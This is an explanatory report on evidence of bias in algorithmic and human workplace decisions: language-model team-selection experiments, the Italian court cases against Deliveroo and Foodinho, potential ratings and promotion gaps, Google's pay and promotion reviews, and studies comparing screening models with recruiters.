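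Outside researchers can test hiring by sending invented résumés to an employer, but they can't add invented employees to its internal market. The closest independent evidence therefore comes from experiments in which language models put teams together.

### Language models that pick a software team

One such experiment, *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), used real profiles from GitHub, a website where software developers share code. The researchers collected profiles from each year between 2021 and 2025 and kept those with an English biography, stated pronouns and a location in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India or Nigeria. They drew 1,000 developers from these profiles and formed 100 groups of ten, with two people from each country in every group.

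Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat) acted as recruiters. Each model had to choose six people from each group and give each of them one task from a list of 56, ranging from coding and testing to clerical work and project management. The researchers repeated this ten times for every group, which produced 1,000 team choices per model. The prompt didn't describe the project, so there is no way to tell from the experiment which six people were the best choice.

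Because the profiles were not matched pairs, two developers with different pronouns also differed in experience, skills and writing style. Any of these differences could explain why a model preferred one of them. To separate the effects, the researchers measured features of each biography, including its length and tone, years of experience, signs of seniority, degrees, employers and the technologies it mentioned. They then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

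The results are odds ratios, which are easier to read as percentages. A model chose six out of ten people, so a typical candidate had a 60% chance of being chosen, or odds of 6 to 4. For GPT-4o-mini, the odds ratio for "she/her" compared with "he/him" was 0.79, which lowers a 60% chance to about 54%. The table converts the other results in the same way, comparing pronouns with "he/him" and countries with the United States.

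| Profile | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/her | 54% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| they/them | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Brazil | no clear difference | 68% | 70% |
| India | no clear difference | no clear difference | 70% |

The paper's introduction doesn't always match these figures. It states that candidates from Nigeria and those using "she/her" had lower chances of selection. In the results, Nigerian candidates had higher chances than Americans in all three models, and "she/her" lowered the chances only in GPT-4o-mini.

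The controls for experience are also rough, because they rely on what people chose to write in a short biography. Each stated year of experience lowered the odds of selection by 3% to 5%, while mentioning a communication platform raised them by a factor of 1.7 to 4.4. Either the models were selecting on keywords, or the measure doesn't capture experience very well. If the second is true, differences in real experience could account for some of the gaps between groups.

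Another problem is that the analysis treated each of the ten runs as new evidence, but repeating a question adds little if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. In the worst case, with ten identical answers, the margins of error should be about three times as wide (√10), and none of the gaps in the table for country or "she/her" would be statistically significant. The gap for "they/them" would still be significant, but it may be based on a small number of people, since few developers state these pronouns.

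The models come from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, as they did in the tests of names on résumés.

### Who gets which task

The experiment's second part is closer to the question of visible work because it examined the tasks that models gave to the people they had chosen. The researchers grouped the tasks into 15 categories and compared each with coding, the most common one. If a model gives men 20 organisational tasks for every 100 coding tasks, a ratio of 0.24 for women means that it gives them about 5 for every 100. The ratio doesn't show that women got less coding, and they may have got more.

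This table gives the ratios for organisational tasks, such as managing a project, again compared with "he/him" or with the United States.

| Profile | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/her | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Nigeria | 0.45 | 0.46 | no clear difference |
| Brazil | 2.93 | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| India | 1.89 | 3.17 | 2.09 |
| United Kingdom | 2.09 | 3.40 | no clear difference |

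All three models gave candidates using "she/her" organisational work less often, relative to coding. If a company assigned work this way, fewer women would gain experience running projects. Nigerian candidates were more likely than Americans to be picked for a team but, in two of the models, less likely to organise it. An audit that checked only who was selected would have missed these differences in roles.

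Other parts of the paper's account fit its numbers less well. Parziale and colleagues write that the models disproportionately gave clerical, communicative or supportive tasks to candidates using "she/her". But the ratios for clerical tasks were far below 1 (0.14 in DeepSeek Chat and 0.07 in Claude 3.5 Haiku), as was DeepSeek Chat's ratio for supportive tasks (0.16). Some ratios are also implausibly large. DeepSeek Chat's ratio for "they/them" candidates and software tasks was 48, which probably reflects a handful of people. The researchers acknowledge that categories with few people can give unstable estimates.

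The study extends two earlier ones. Nakano and others gave ChatGPT 3,657 GitHub profiles from the United States, India, Nigeria and Poland. ChatGPT favoured some regions, and it more often assigned Americans to be data scientists and Nigerians to be software engineers. Changing only a candidate's location could change whether ChatGPT picked the person. This matched-pair test is better evidence than the later study provides that location itself has an effect, although the profiles date from 2019 to 2023 and the test covered only one chatbot.

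In the other study, Treude and others examined which pronoun a language model associated with each of the same 56 tasks. The model linked "he" to gathering a project's requirements in only 6% of cases, but to testing software in every case. Models that assigned work according to these stereotypes would give women more of the requirements work. But in Parziale and colleagues' experiment, all three models gave women less of it relative to coding, with ratios of 0.46, 0.15 and 0.03. So testing a model's language for stereotypes may not predict how the same kind of model will divide up work.

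### Deliveroo's queue for shifts

Assignments affect income more immediately on delivery platforms, where a courier without a shift or an order may earn nothing. Ride platforms such as Uber usually offer trips one at a time to drivers who have logged on. Drivers for Uber and Ola have gone to court to find out how the companies use their data. The most detailed public record of a ranking system concerns Deliveroo, which let couriers in Italy book shifts in advance.

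Three unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019. By their account, as set out in the court's order of 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021), Deliveroo scored each rider on reliability and participation, using the previous 14 days of booked sessions. A rider's score fell unless they logged in within a booked session's delivery zone no more than 15 minutes after it began, or cancelled at least 24 hours ahead. Every Sunday the app told riders when they could book sessions for the following week. The riders with the best scores could start booking at 11:00 on Monday, the next group at 15:00 and the last at 17:00, by which time many of the sessions had gone.

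The unions objected that the system ignored the reason for an absence. A rider who booked ten sessions and missed two had the same attendance rate whether he was on strike, ill, looking after a sick child or asleep. The unions also alleged that Deliveroo introduced the ranking around the time of the riders' first strikes, in 2017 and 2018.

Deliveroo disputed much of this. It argued that booking was optional, because riders could log on and receive orders without it, and that riders could cancel a session right up to its start without affecting their statistics. It also said that "Frank", the algorithm that distributed orders, was entirely separate and did not use these statistics. Some accounts have missed this distinction. For example, the title of Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* calls Frank the discriminatory algorithm.

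On 2 November 2020, less than four weeks before the final hearing, Deliveroo stopped using the statistics to decide who could book first. It then asked the court to close the case because the system no longer existed. The judge refused because the unions also wanted a finding of past discrimination and damages for it. She held that anti-discrimination law protects riders regardless of what their contracts call them. An Italian statute extends this protection to self-employed delivery riders, which rules out the kind of contractor defence that iTutorGroup raised in the United States.

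The judge found that the booking system amounted to indirect discrimination. She ordered Deliveroo to publicise the decision and pay €50,000 in damages. The money went to the unions, according to *Controvento* (2026), a handbook by NIdiL CGIL, one of the unions in the case. IOE, an employers' organisation, reports the same sum in *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*.

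The court ruled on the rule itself rather than its effect on particular riders. Deliveroo told the press that the judgment was about a "historic optional booking model" it no longer used, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. DP Tribune reports that the company also objected that no actual case of discrimination had emerged at the trial. Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* likewise describes the order as declaring the system potentially discriminatory. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how many riders lost shifts because they had been ill or on strike. The unions didn't need that number to win, because a rule that lowers the score for every absence must also lower it for absences the law protects.

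Some of the evidence came from riders. NIdiL CGIL credits Antonio Prisco, a rider and union activist in Naples, who spent months recording how the app distributed orders, including waiting times, scores and penalties, and collecting screenshots from other riders.

It is unclear whether a higher court has reviewed the ruling. The union's handbook states that the Bologna appeal court upheld it in December 2023. But according to WageIndicator's *Deliveroo convicted of anti-union behaviour* (2023), the court's decision against Deliveroo that month concerned pressure on riders to accept a contract negotiated by another union.

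### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho, the Italian company behind the Glovo delivery app, ran a similar system and has faced cases before both the courts and the data protection authority, the Garante. A court hearing a discrimination claim decides whether a rule disadvantages a protected group, while the Garante checks whether a company handles personal data lawfully and can explain and correct its automated decisions.

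The Garante acted first, fining Foodinho €2.6 million in July 2021 and ordering it to change the algorithms that managed its 19,000 riders, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, Foodinho hadn't adequately explained how its order management system worked, hadn't ensured that rider ratings were accurate, and had given riders no way to challenge a decision or have a person review it. The Garante also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because the algorithms that managed about 8,000 riders lacked transparency, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

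In November 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) ruled on a discrimination case that three unions had brought against Foodinho over its "excellence" score. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that the score rewarded riders who made more deliveries and who worked at peak times such as evenings, weekends and holidays. Riders with higher scores had more choice of future shifts.

The court found that this discriminated against disabled and older riders and those with family responsibilities, who can't always work extra or late hours. According to NIdiL CGIL, the court also found that rewarding work in high-demand hours disadvantaged Jews who observe the Sabbath, and that the penalty for missing a booked session discriminated against strikers. It rejected the unions' claim that the app's face recognition discriminated by geographical origin. Foodinho had to stop using the discriminatory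 criteria, consult the unions and then draw up a plan to undo the criteria's effects, publish the judgment and pay the unions €40,000.

The excellence score shows that a criterion can measure something a company needs and still be discriminatory. Foodinho needed riders on Saturday nights, and it could have attracted those who were free by paying more for those hours. But the score also gave riders who couldn't work on Saturday night a worse choice of shifts on Tuesday.

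A year later, on 13 November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Investigators had inspected the company several times between December 2022 and July 2023, according to Garante Privacy (2024). Eurofound (2024), an EU research agency, notes that the company had continued several practices despite the earlier fine for similar breaches, and that it sent riders standardised messages when it blocked or deactivated their accounts. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the company's breaches included violating the EU data protection rule that lets people contest certain automated decisions. Each of the two fines comes to about €140 per rider. The company then asked for more time to make the required changes because they were technically complex, and the Garante gave it another 90 days, according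 to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

In May 2025 Glovo introduced "free login" in Italy, which lets riders connect without booking a shift. This removes the queue, but software still decides who gets each order. According to NIdiL CGIL, a Milan judge ruling on heat protection in August 2025 found that the app still controlled riders' work by tracking their location and matching them with orders. Foodinho has also been under court supervision since February 2026 in a separate case about pay. *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that prosecutors in that case allege that an opaque algorithm leaves out about three of every ten hours riders work.

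## How do ratings and predictions affect who is promoted?

At the end of Ruth's first year, her manager has to sum up her work in a rating, usually one number on a short scale with a few paragraphs of explanation. The rating depends partly on the work she was given. In *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, Bircan, Friebel and Stahl analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution where women faced a substantial promotion gap early in their careers. They found that the choice of who led project teams was crucial in explaining the gap.

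### From yearly rating to shortlist

Some managers rate more generously than others, so companies often hold calibration meetings, where managers compare their ratings and adjust any that look out of line.

Many large employers also use a nine-box grid, a chart that rates each employee low, medium or high on performance and on potential. The performance rating is based on past work, so a store manager's might depend on whether she met her sales targets. Potential is a forecast of what a person could contribute, perhaps in a bigger job, and companies rarely define it closely. In a 2014 review of research on talent management, Cappelli and Keller saw "little reason to believe that this process should produce valid information". But the grid is free and simple, and vendors such as Workday and SAP include it in their personnel software.

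When a job opens up, the manager filling it may ask HR for a list of people with strong ratings. Employees rarely see their own ratings. An employer may also predict who is likely to leave, or add a test such as the video interview that D.K. took when she applied for promotion at Intuit.

### Nine boxes at a retail chain

The most detailed evidence on these ratings comes from *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022; finalised in 2025), which uses the records of 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain from 2011 to 2015. Managers rated their staff once a year, and the ratings were then reviewed at district meetings but rarely changed.

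Women made up 56% of the chain's entry-level workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers. Each year the chain promoted 12.6% of the men on the management track and 11.0% of the women, according to the final version's *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025). The impact ratio is 0.87, above the four-fifths threshold, but a gap like this compounds over several promotions.

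Performance ratings can't explain the gap, because women's were better than men's. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating and 21% less likely to get the lowest. But they were 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential.

The table shows the chain's yearly promotion rate for men and women in each box, with men first. It leaves out the box for low performance and high potential, which the chain reserved for new hires.

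| Potential | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | – | 21%, 25% | 35%, 33% |
| Medium | 7%, 4% | 17%, 15% | 25%, 25% |
| Low | 3%, 3% | 9%, 8% | 8%, 6% |

Top performers with low potential ratings were less likely to be promoted than average performers with medium potential ratings. Personnel managers sometimes call these top performers "workhorses". The group included 16% of the women and 12% of the men.

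Differences in potential ratings accounted for 0.9 of the 1.64 percentage point gap in promotion between men and women, or about 55%. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the difference in how often men and women got each rating by the effect of that rating on promotion. The same calculation for performance ratings gave −0.16 points, because women's higher ratings should have put them slightly ahead. In the 2022 version, the share explained by potential ratings fell to a third when the researchers compared people at the same location with similar performance ratings, age, race and length of service.

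### Testing whether the potential ratings were wrong

These figures don't show that the ratings were unfair, because the women may have had less potential. To test this, Benson and colleagues took men and women with the same performance and potential ratings and compared their performance ratings a year later. If the potential ratings had been equally accurate for both sexes, the two groups should have done equally well.

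Women scored 0.033 points higher on the three-point scale than men who had started with the same potential ratings. That difference is small, but with so many employees it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Employees with medium potential typically scored 0.09 points higher a year later than those with low potential, so the women's advantage was about a third of the gap between those two ratings. The same was true of women the chain had promoted. Yet managers kept giving women lower potential ratings than these men.

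A second test covered people who were promoted only because the chain had many vacancies that year that people in their job could be promoted into. If the chain held women to a higher standard, these women should later perform better than the men. The women's later performance ratings were about 0.03 points above those of colleagues in the same job, while the men's were about 0.02 points below. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight, so this result is much weaker evidence than the first.

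Both tests measure later performance with ratings that managers also assign. If managers gave women higher performance ratings than they deserved, perhaps to make up for not promoting them, women would seem to outperform their forecasts. Benson and colleagues consider this unlikely because the chain kept the ratings secret, so a generous rating would not have consoled anyone. They also had sales records for 1,062 people who had nine-box ratings at some point. Women's sales relative to their targets were about 10% higher than men's, and their performance ratings were also higher, but their potential ratings were lower.

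The gap was also large among employees over 50, who are less likely to have young children at home. This suggests that women turning down promotions because of their children doesn't fully explain it, though the researchers couldn't see who had refused an offer. Moving house did matter, as women were 62% less likely than men to be promoted to a job in another state, and potential ratings explained only 12% of that gap. But nine out of ten promotions were within the same state. For those, women were 10% less likely than men to be promoted, and potential ratings explained 77% of the gap.

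Another possibility is that managers gave women lower ratings because they expected them to take more leave. Women took only about 0.05 months more leave per year. To justify the gap in potential ratings, managers would have had to expect about four extra months.

Another possible explanation is that managers take "potential" to mean the chance of becoming chief executive in twenty years. The data cover too few years to test such forecasts, but Benson and colleagues doubt that they would help a company choose a department manager.

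### A second company with a different pattern

The retail chain may not be typical. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, studied 20,199 employees of a wholesale company that operates in more than 30 European and Asian countries. Women there did not have better performance ratings than men (an average of 2.40 against 2.42 on a four-point scale), and their potential ratings were lower (1.50 against 1.65 on a three-point scale). Over the following months the company promoted 3.8% of the women and 4.4% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.86, almost the same as at the retail chain.

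The gap in potential ratings was larger at the wholesaler studied by Kordsmeyer and colleagues (0.15 points) than at the company studied by Benson and colleagues (0.08 points), although Kordsmeyer and colleagues call their gap small and Benson and colleagues call theirs substantial. The companies may have used their scales differently. The wholesaler's gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers took into account which of the company's 43 subcompanies people worked for. Part of the gap may therefore come from women working in subcompanies where managers rate everyone lower.

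Ratings predicted promotion about equally well for men and women at the wholesaler. This suggests that the company treated the same rating alike for both sexes, but it doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. The researchers didn't test whether women later outperformed men with the same potential rating.

In an experiment described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Gender Influences How Managers Evaluate an Employee’s Past Performance and Future Potential*, business professionals received identical information about an invented high-performing employee with either a man's or a woman's name and picture. They attributed the man's performance more to ability and the woman's more to luck or effort. A manager who thinks this way could give a man and a woman the same high rating for the past year and still expect less from the woman in a bigger job.

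### Predicting who will leave

Employers also try to predict who will quit. *Google works out mathematical formula* (Peacock, 2009), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google was using appraisals and pay and promotion histories to identify which of its 20,000 employees were likely to leave. Laszlo Bock, its head of personnel in the United States, said the formula could "get inside people's heads even before they know they might leave".

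For three years, the retail chain instead used people's judgment to rate each employee's "risk of loss" as low, moderate or high. About 21% of employees rated low left within a year, compared with 25% of those rated moderate and 35% of those rated high. The ratings were therefore informative, but most employees rated high still stayed.

The company seems to have rewarded people for being likely to leave. Under male managers, employees rated at high risk of leaving had a yearly promotion rate 4.3 percentage points higher than low-risk employees with the same nine-box ratings (the average rate was 10.6%). Their performance a year later was no better.

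Men benefited more from this because managers correctly thought they were more likely to leave. When the chain promoted somebody else on their team, men were 32% more likely than usual to leave, while women with the same ratings were 12% more likely. A company may have a good reason to promote someone it would otherwise lose, since replacing people is expensive. Benson and colleagues had no data on those costs, so they couldn't tell whether the policy benefited the chain.

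The summary of *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025) lists retention and stereotyping as the two mechanisms behind the gender gap in potential ratings. But risk-of-loss ratings explain only 12% to 14% of that gap, so most of it must have other causes. The evidence for stereotyping is indirect. For example, the gap was wider in counties where fewer women held management jobs, but those counties may differ in other ways.

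### Correcting the ratings or dropping them

In the 2022 version, Benson and colleagues estimated what would happen if the chain ignored both sex and potential ratings when it promoted people. The promotion gap would shrink from 1.7 to 0.6 percentage points, but the people promoted would get lower scores in their next performance rating. Although the potential ratings were biased, they still contained information about who would do well. An employer can't judge from past performance alone whether a good salesperson will be a good manager.

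The researchers also tried raising the potential rating of every top-performing woman by one step. This closed the gap and improved the expected performance of the people promoted. They offer it as a demonstration rather than a policy, because managers could cancel it out by rating women lower. Raising only women's ratings would also invite disparate treatment claims from men.

Giving women female managers wouldn't clearly help. The gap between men's and women's potential ratings was smaller under female managers, but they gave everyone lower potential ratings. In Somers's *Women are less likely than men to be promoted*, Li advises companies to define potential, make managers justify their scores and track how people actually perform.

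All these ratings are human judgments. If the chain trained a model to predict who has "high potential", the ratings would be its labels, and the labels would contain their bias.

### Google's promotion formula

Prasad Setty, who founded Google's people analytics team, described in an interview for SHRM's *In First Person* how the company came close to automating some promotion decisions. Committees of senior engineers spent a lot of time every six months deciding which software engineers to promote. Setty's team used past cases to build a formula that could make some of these decisions. For 30% of cases, it reached the same decision as the committee 90% of the time.

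Setty's team hoped to let the formula decide those cases instead of the committees, and then more cases as it improved. The senior engineers hated the idea, even though they built algorithms themselves. They didn't want to "hide behind a black box" when a colleague asked why he hadn't been promoted. They did want to know which factors had mattered most, so that they could train new committee members to judge cases more consistently. According to Quartz, which reported an earlier talk by Setty, Google never used the formula to decide promotions.

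If Google had used the formula on 100 cases, the formula would have decided about 30, and about three of those decisions would have differed from the committee's. Setty doesn't say whether those three people would have gained or lost a promotion. He also doesn't say whether the 30 cases were mostly obvious ones, which would make the 90% agreement less impressive.

Agreement with the committee does not mean that a decision was correct, either. In the talk, Setty said the formula could make "the right decision" in those cases, but in the interview he said "the same decision". The second description is more accurate, because his team compared the formula with the committees' past decisions and not with how well people did after promotion.

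Setty concluded that analytics should help people decide, not replace them. He added that even the best models in social science explain only about 30% of the variation between people. Other employers have given formulas more power over staff, including American school districts that rated teachers on their pupils' test results.

### When a fairness review compares the wrong people

A company may run its own statistical review to check for bias in its ratings, promotions or pay. The review usually compares people with the same job, level and performance rating, since a senior engineer ought to earn more than a junior one. But if the company places women in lower levels than equally qualified men, comparing people within a level hides that bias.

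Suppose a company hires 100 men and 100 women. In each group, half have four years' experience and half are new graduates. The company puts all 50 experienced men in Level 4, but only 30 of the 50 experienced women. It puts the other 20 women in Level 3 with the new graduates, where they do so well that each gets a bonus.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, paid $140,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Level 3 with a bonus, paid $110,000 | 0 | 20 |
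| Level 3, paid $100,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Average pay | $120,000 | $114,000 |
| Average pay in Level 3 | $100,000 | $102,857 |

Women earn $6,000 less than men on average. But comparing pay within each level would show no gap in Level 4 and men in Level 3 earning about $2,900 less than women. If the company gave those men a raise to close that gap, women's overall disadvantage would grow to about $7,400. Comparing only people at the same level with the same performance would show no gap, because no man in Level 3 got the bonus.

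Google's review of its 2018 pay, published in March 2019, raised this question. Google sets pay with a formula based on job, location, level and performance, and managers can then adjust the result. Every year it checks for unexplained differences between groups. Google's *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably* reported that the review covered 91% of employees and led to raises worth $9.7 million for 10,677 people. The year before, 228 employees received a total of about $270,000. Both figures rose partly because the review found that men in one large group, Level 4 software engineers, had received less discretionary money than women.

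Critics said the result could give a false impression. Joelle Emerson, who runs the diversity consultancy Paradigm, told the New York Times that Google was promoting a "flawed and incomplete sense of equality", in an article the Bend Bulletin reprinted as *Google discovers that company wage gap favors women* (2019). Kelly Ellis, a former Google engineer who was suing the company, alleged that it had hired her at Level 3, the level for new graduates, although she had four years' experience. Within weeks, she said, it hired a man who had graduated the same year as her and placed him at Level 4, which came with a higher salary and better chances of bonuses and raises.

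Google denied paying women less but agreed that comparing people in similar jobs was not a complete measure of equity. In a post, it said that levels, performance ratings and promotions all affect pay, and announced a review of how it assigned levels to new employees. The published figures don't show whether anything like the invented example above happened at Google, and a comparison within levels can't rule it out.

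The measured pay gap between men and women can vary greatly with the comparison used. David Neumark, an economist whose analysis Ellis and the other plaintiffs cited, estimated that women at Google earned about $2,000 a year less than men on paper, but might be losing $17,000 a year through discriminatory job classifications, according to UC Irvine's *Women at Google miss out on thousands of dollars* (2020). Google's *UK Gender Pay Report 2019* gives a median hourly pay gap of 19% in favour of men, but reports no significant gap after accounting for role and other factors.

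In 2022 Google agreed to pay $118 million to settle the lawsuit, which covered about 15,500 women in California. That is about $7,600 each before legal fees. The settlement also required an independent expert to analyse how Google assigned levels to new employees and a labour economist to review its pay studies, according to the plaintiffs' announcement, Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs and Google Agree to $118 Million Settlement* (2022). Google had to consider the expert's recommendations in good faith, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ellis v. Google*. The company said it strongly believed in the equity of its policies and practices, in a statement quoted in Gordon's *Google is paying $118 million to settle a lawsuit* (2022). The settlement did not determine whether Google had placed women in the wrong levels.

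Women at the retail chain earned 12.5% less than men, but only 3.7% less than men at the same job level. The chain could truthfully report only the second figure and leave out that it promoted women less often. Benson and colleagues therefore left job level out of their main comparisons. The chain could also report that men and women with the same potential rating had similar chances of promotion, even if the ratings were biased.

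Leaving out every control would also be misleading, because some differences in level reflect real differences in experience or skill. An employer can publish the gap with and without controls and check whether each control is itself fair. To check whether level is a fair control, it would compare the starting levels of men and women who had similar experience when hired.

### Language models in performance reviews

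Some employers now use language models in performance reviews. JPMorgan Chase let employees draft reviews with its in-house model, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. Others have begun to count employees' use of AI as part of their performance. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in April 2025 that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Business Insider reported later that year that from 2026 Meta would assess employees on what they had achieved with AI.

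A drafting tool could save Ruth's manager a lot of time, and it might help a manager who writes badly describe a good employee fairly. But if Ruth's manager types only "reliable, good with difficult customers", the model has to fill a page from very little information, and people in a calibration meeting may mistake the result for detailed evidence. The model's choice of adjectives could also affect Ruth's rating if a second model turned her review into a score. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, "male" adjectives raised a model's salary estimates for otherwise identical résumés.

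If an employer counts how often employees use AI, someone who works three days a week will probably record about 60% as many uses as a full-time colleague who works in the same way. More women than men work part-time in many countries, so a raw count could lower women's ratings. Employees who spend the day on the phone or use assistive software may also have fewer chances to use the approved tools. The employer would still need to check whether people who use the tools more do better work.

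There is very little evidence on whether these practices affect some groups more than others. Audits of how language models respond to different names mostly used invented applicants, whereas a manager writing a performance review has known the employee for a year and chooses what to tell the model. An employer could run a matched-pair test on its own drafting tool by submitting the same notes under different names. To find out whether the drafts change ratings, it could introduce the tool in some teams before others and compare the rating gaps between groups in teams with and without it.

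## Are decisions fairer with the algorithm, without it, or with a person checking it?

Employers that use software to choose people usually keep a person in the process, and they point to that person when somebody doubts the software. Retorio called its video product a tool to assist people, and Gloat's article advised companies to let managers decide among the matches. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Some laws also rely on human review as a safeguard.

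Some researchers have tested these arrangements by looking at whether the people chosen turn out to be good at the job, and others by looking at whether different groups have similar chances of being chosen.

### The case for the algorithm

Human screening is a low standard for an algorithm to beat. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. It cites another in which a recruiter at an elite firm explained a choice by saying, "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love."

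Software has faults too, but an employer can test it more thoroughly. Ruth's insurer could run 10,000 pairs of résumés through its model overnight, find that it marks down career breaks, change it and run the same pairs again. A hiring manager given the same test would get tired and would probably notice the pairs.

In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men unless they could see the applicants' AI scores. The researchers calculated that using the AI would reduce gender diversity only if it were substantially biased against women. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues report that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the job market substantially better than recruiters did. That success is only a partial measure of merit, because it also depends on other employers' preferences.

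Some tools help by adding information. In two experiments described in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The AI's ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information.

### Managers who overrule the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers who appeared to overrule a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. They studied 15 firms that filled the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

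The test itself was useful. Firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. In the 2017 version of the paper, Hoffman and colleagues estimate that it lengthened the time people stayed by about 25%. Longer stays mattered to the firms because they paid workers through the first several weeks of training, and the median worker left after 99 days.

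The researchers measured how often managers overruled the test by counting exceptions. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The manager has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

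Managers who overruled the test more often did not make better hires, which suggests they were not noticing something it missed. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time than those hired by other managers at the same location. When managers hired an applicant rated red and then, in a later month, one rated green from the same pool, the green hires stayed about 14% longer. When the first hire was rated yellow, the difference was only 4%, which could be chance. The researchers had output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and it was no better among people hired by managers who made more exceptions.

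The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green had declined would look like an exception. They got the same result when they limited the analysis to pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Managers also chose how often to overrule the test, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The job was simple, and a manager's impression may be more useful when hiring for a more complex job, such as claims analyst.

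This evidence is mostly about the quality of hires. Hoffman and colleagues call a manager biased if the manager's preferences or mistakes harm the firm, whether or not a protected group suffers. They measure quality mainly by how long people stay in the job, which can count against groups that leave sooner because of harassment. Fewer exceptions would have made hiring at these firms more consistent, but not necessarily fairer.

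### A model that disagreed with the recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) has stronger evidence because it reports a randomised experiment at a large company. The company was hiring software engineers and had trained a model on past applications to predict who would get an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of these and put the other half through its usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

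Human screeners interviewed about half of the model's picks on their own. Automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected. Of these added candidates, 37% passed the interviews. The added candidates were 14% more likely to get an offer than those chosen by both the model and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they added and deleted more lines of code per day, a rough measure of productivity.

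The model also led the company to hire more women, more people from racial minorities and more graduates of less prestigious colleges. Cowgill's paper is a working draft with some comparison figures still blank, and it covers one job in one location.

Cowgill argues that a model trained on a company's past decisions could be less prejudiced than the company because the recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose they usually reject applicants from little-known colleges but occasionally interview a few. If those few do well, the model learns that the college doesn't matter much. If the recruiters had rejected all of them, the model would have had no such cases to learn from and would have copied the prejudice. Inconsistency doesn't help if interviewers also mark down the same group severely enough, because the interview results the model learns from are then wrong too.

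The experiment also measured how much a recommendation changes screeners' decisions. Screeners who didn't know the model's choice agreed with it on 60% of the candidates still in the running. Those who were told that the algorithm had suggested an interview agreed on 85%, although they knew nothing about how it worked or how accurate it was. The recommendation therefore turned a "no" into a "yes" for about 25 candidates in every 100. Agreeing was easy because the company had already decided to interview these people. Adding the screeners' ratings to the model's score did not improve Cowgill's predictions of who would pass.

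### Software that takes a chance on unfamiliar candidates

Cowgill's model learned about unusual candidates by chance. Li, Raymond and Bergman examined what would happen if the software sought them out. They used 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage. They compared the recruiters with two models that predicted who would be hired if interviewed.

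Suppose both models estimate a 10% chance for two applicants. Their data include thousands of people like the first, whose true chance is probably between 9% and 11%, but only 30 like the second, whose true chance could be as high as 20%. The standard model treats the two as equal. The exploring model ranks people by the top of their range, so it picks the second applicant and learns from the result.

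| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Black and Hispanic interview rate ÷ everyone else's | 0.69 | 0.29 | 2.15 |

The last row compares the second row with the applicant pool, which was 13% Black or Hispanic. The standard model's choices were three times as likely to be hired as the recruiters', but the model moved the company much further below the four-fifths threshold. The exploring model was nearly as accurate but reversed the gap. It would have interviewed everyone else at 0.47 times the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants, which is also a warning sign. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did.

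The models in the table were given applicants' race and sex, so an American employer using them would risk a disparate treatment claim. Versions without that information still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

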